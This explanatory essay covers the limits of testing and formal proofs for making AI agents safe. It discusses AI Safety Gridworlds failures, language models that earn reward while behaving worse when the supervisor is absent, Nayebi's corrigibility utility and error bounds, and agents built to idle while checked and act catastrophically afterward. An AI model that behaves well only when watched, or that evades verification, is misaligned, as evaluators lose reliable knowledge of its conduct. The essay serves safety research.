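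Repeating a test does not show how an agent behaves in conditions the test never includes. Suppose 2 per cent of an agent's real tasks involve a situation missing from the test, and the agent always does damage there. It will cause damage in at least 2 per cent of its real tasks, however many test runs it has passed. The missing situation need not look unusual. In another test, *AI Safety Gridworlds* trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then moved the bridge by one square. A successful crossing earns 50 points minus 1 per step, but the two algorithms averaged −78.5 and −72.5 after the move, and some agents ran straight at the lava.

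An agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. *AI Safety Gridworlds* compares this to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test, and models it with a supervisor who is present half the time. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on a forbidden square only if the supervisor is there, but the hidden score deducts the 30 points either way.

Çağatan and Zhao trained language models on this task. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although its training had not fully converged. An agent that avoided the square only under supervision would show the same gap, because half of 30 is 15. An evaluator who tested such an agent only with the supervisor present would never see it misbehave, however many runs they did.

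### What a proof can add

A proof can cover situations that nobody has tested, as long as its assumptions hold there. Nayebi combines low impact with a bounded task reward and three other goals. In the simplest version, an assistant has one move. It can disable its off-switch and act, propose an action and wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It maximises

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

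| Part | What it scores | Range |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | −1 to 1 |
| U₂, off-switch | Minus the change in the expected chance that the off-switch works | −1 to 0 |
| U₃, truth | 1 if everything the assistant says is true, otherwise −1 | −1 or 1 |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change the assistant expects in a set of auxiliary scores | −1 to 0 |
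| U₅, task | How well the task goes | −B to B |

The low-impact part is the version of attainable utility preservation for agents that cannot observe everything. Because the task score is bounded, a better result can add at most 2Bα₅ to the total. The designer can therefore make low impact outweigh the task by choosing weights that satisfy

α₄ · c > 2B · α₅

where c is the size of the smallest impact penalty that must outweigh the task. Similar conditions ensure that deference and truth outweigh everything below them. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet every condition. An action with an impact penalty of 0.1 then lowers the total by 2.1, while the task can raise it by no more than 2.

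The value of c depends on how many auxiliary scores there are. If one score out of ten falls from 1 to 0 when a vase breaks, the penalty is 0.1. With a hundred scores, the penalty is only 0.01, and α₄ must exceed 200 to protect the vase.

Nayebi proves that an assistant that maximises this sum perfectly will wait for approval, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth and incur no impact penalty. The proof holds whichever auxiliary scores the designer picks. If none of them involves the vase, the assistant can satisfy the theorem and still propose a plan that breaks the vase. The proof therefore shows that the assistant obeys the formula, but not that the formula covers the side effects that matter.

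Nayebi shows that an assistant that accepts correction isn't necessarily useful, nor is the reverse true. To prove that the person benefits, he assumes that they refuse any action that, given what they know, looks worse than doing nothing, and that immediate shutdown is not harmful on average. A person who does not know that the short route breaks the vase could meet the first assumption and still approve the route.

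A second theorem allows for imperfect learning. If the assistant plans perfectly but its learned version of U is off by up to ε, the probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or incurs an impact penalty is at most

4ε · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

The three Δs are safety margins, which measure by how much the weights satisfy the conditions. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, so the bound is about 44ε. An error of 0.001 gives a bound of 4.4 per cent, but if the error is above about 0.023, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. Because the low-impact score has a weight of 21, its error must be at most about 0.00005 to keep the error in the total within 0.001.

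Here ε is the largest error in any possible situation, although the paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average. A score that is wrong by 1 in one case in a million has a mean-squared error of only 0.000001 but a largest error of 1. An evaluator can estimate the average from a sample, but not the largest error, so rare failures are a problem for applying the theorem just as they are for testing.

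The multi-round version, which holds only for agents that discount very heavily, also tracks people's loss of control with a number from 0 to 1. Nayebi proves that, if none of the listed failures occurs, the chance that this number exceeds λ within T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.9, this bound is 67 per cent for one round and 96 per cent for ten, so a loss of control could be very likely even when the guarantee holds.

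All these results concern an agent built to the design. Nayebi proves that no program can check every altered agent. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that idles while running it and does something catastrophic if the program ever stops. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent will misbehave would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This does not rule out verifying a particular agent with a simple enough design. Nayebi's other suggestions are to accept statistical guarantees, or to rely on several layers of incentives, detection and response.

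He also argues that checking becomes feasible if it covers only a fixed number of steps, and that a developer could prove the result without revealing the model's weights or its users' data. An agent fails this check if it does not accept shutdown, keep the off-switch working, ensure that any subagents it builds do the same, or otherwise pursue its assigned goal. Low impact is not a separate requirement, so an evaluator would have to add a definition of a side effect.

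The check also counts an agent as safe only if its probability of a violation is exactly zero, which sampling cannot establish. An agent that tossed 100 coins and misbehaved only if all of them landed heads would misbehave about once in 10³⁰ runs. To rule out such behaviour, the checker would have to analyse how the agent works as well as watch what it does.
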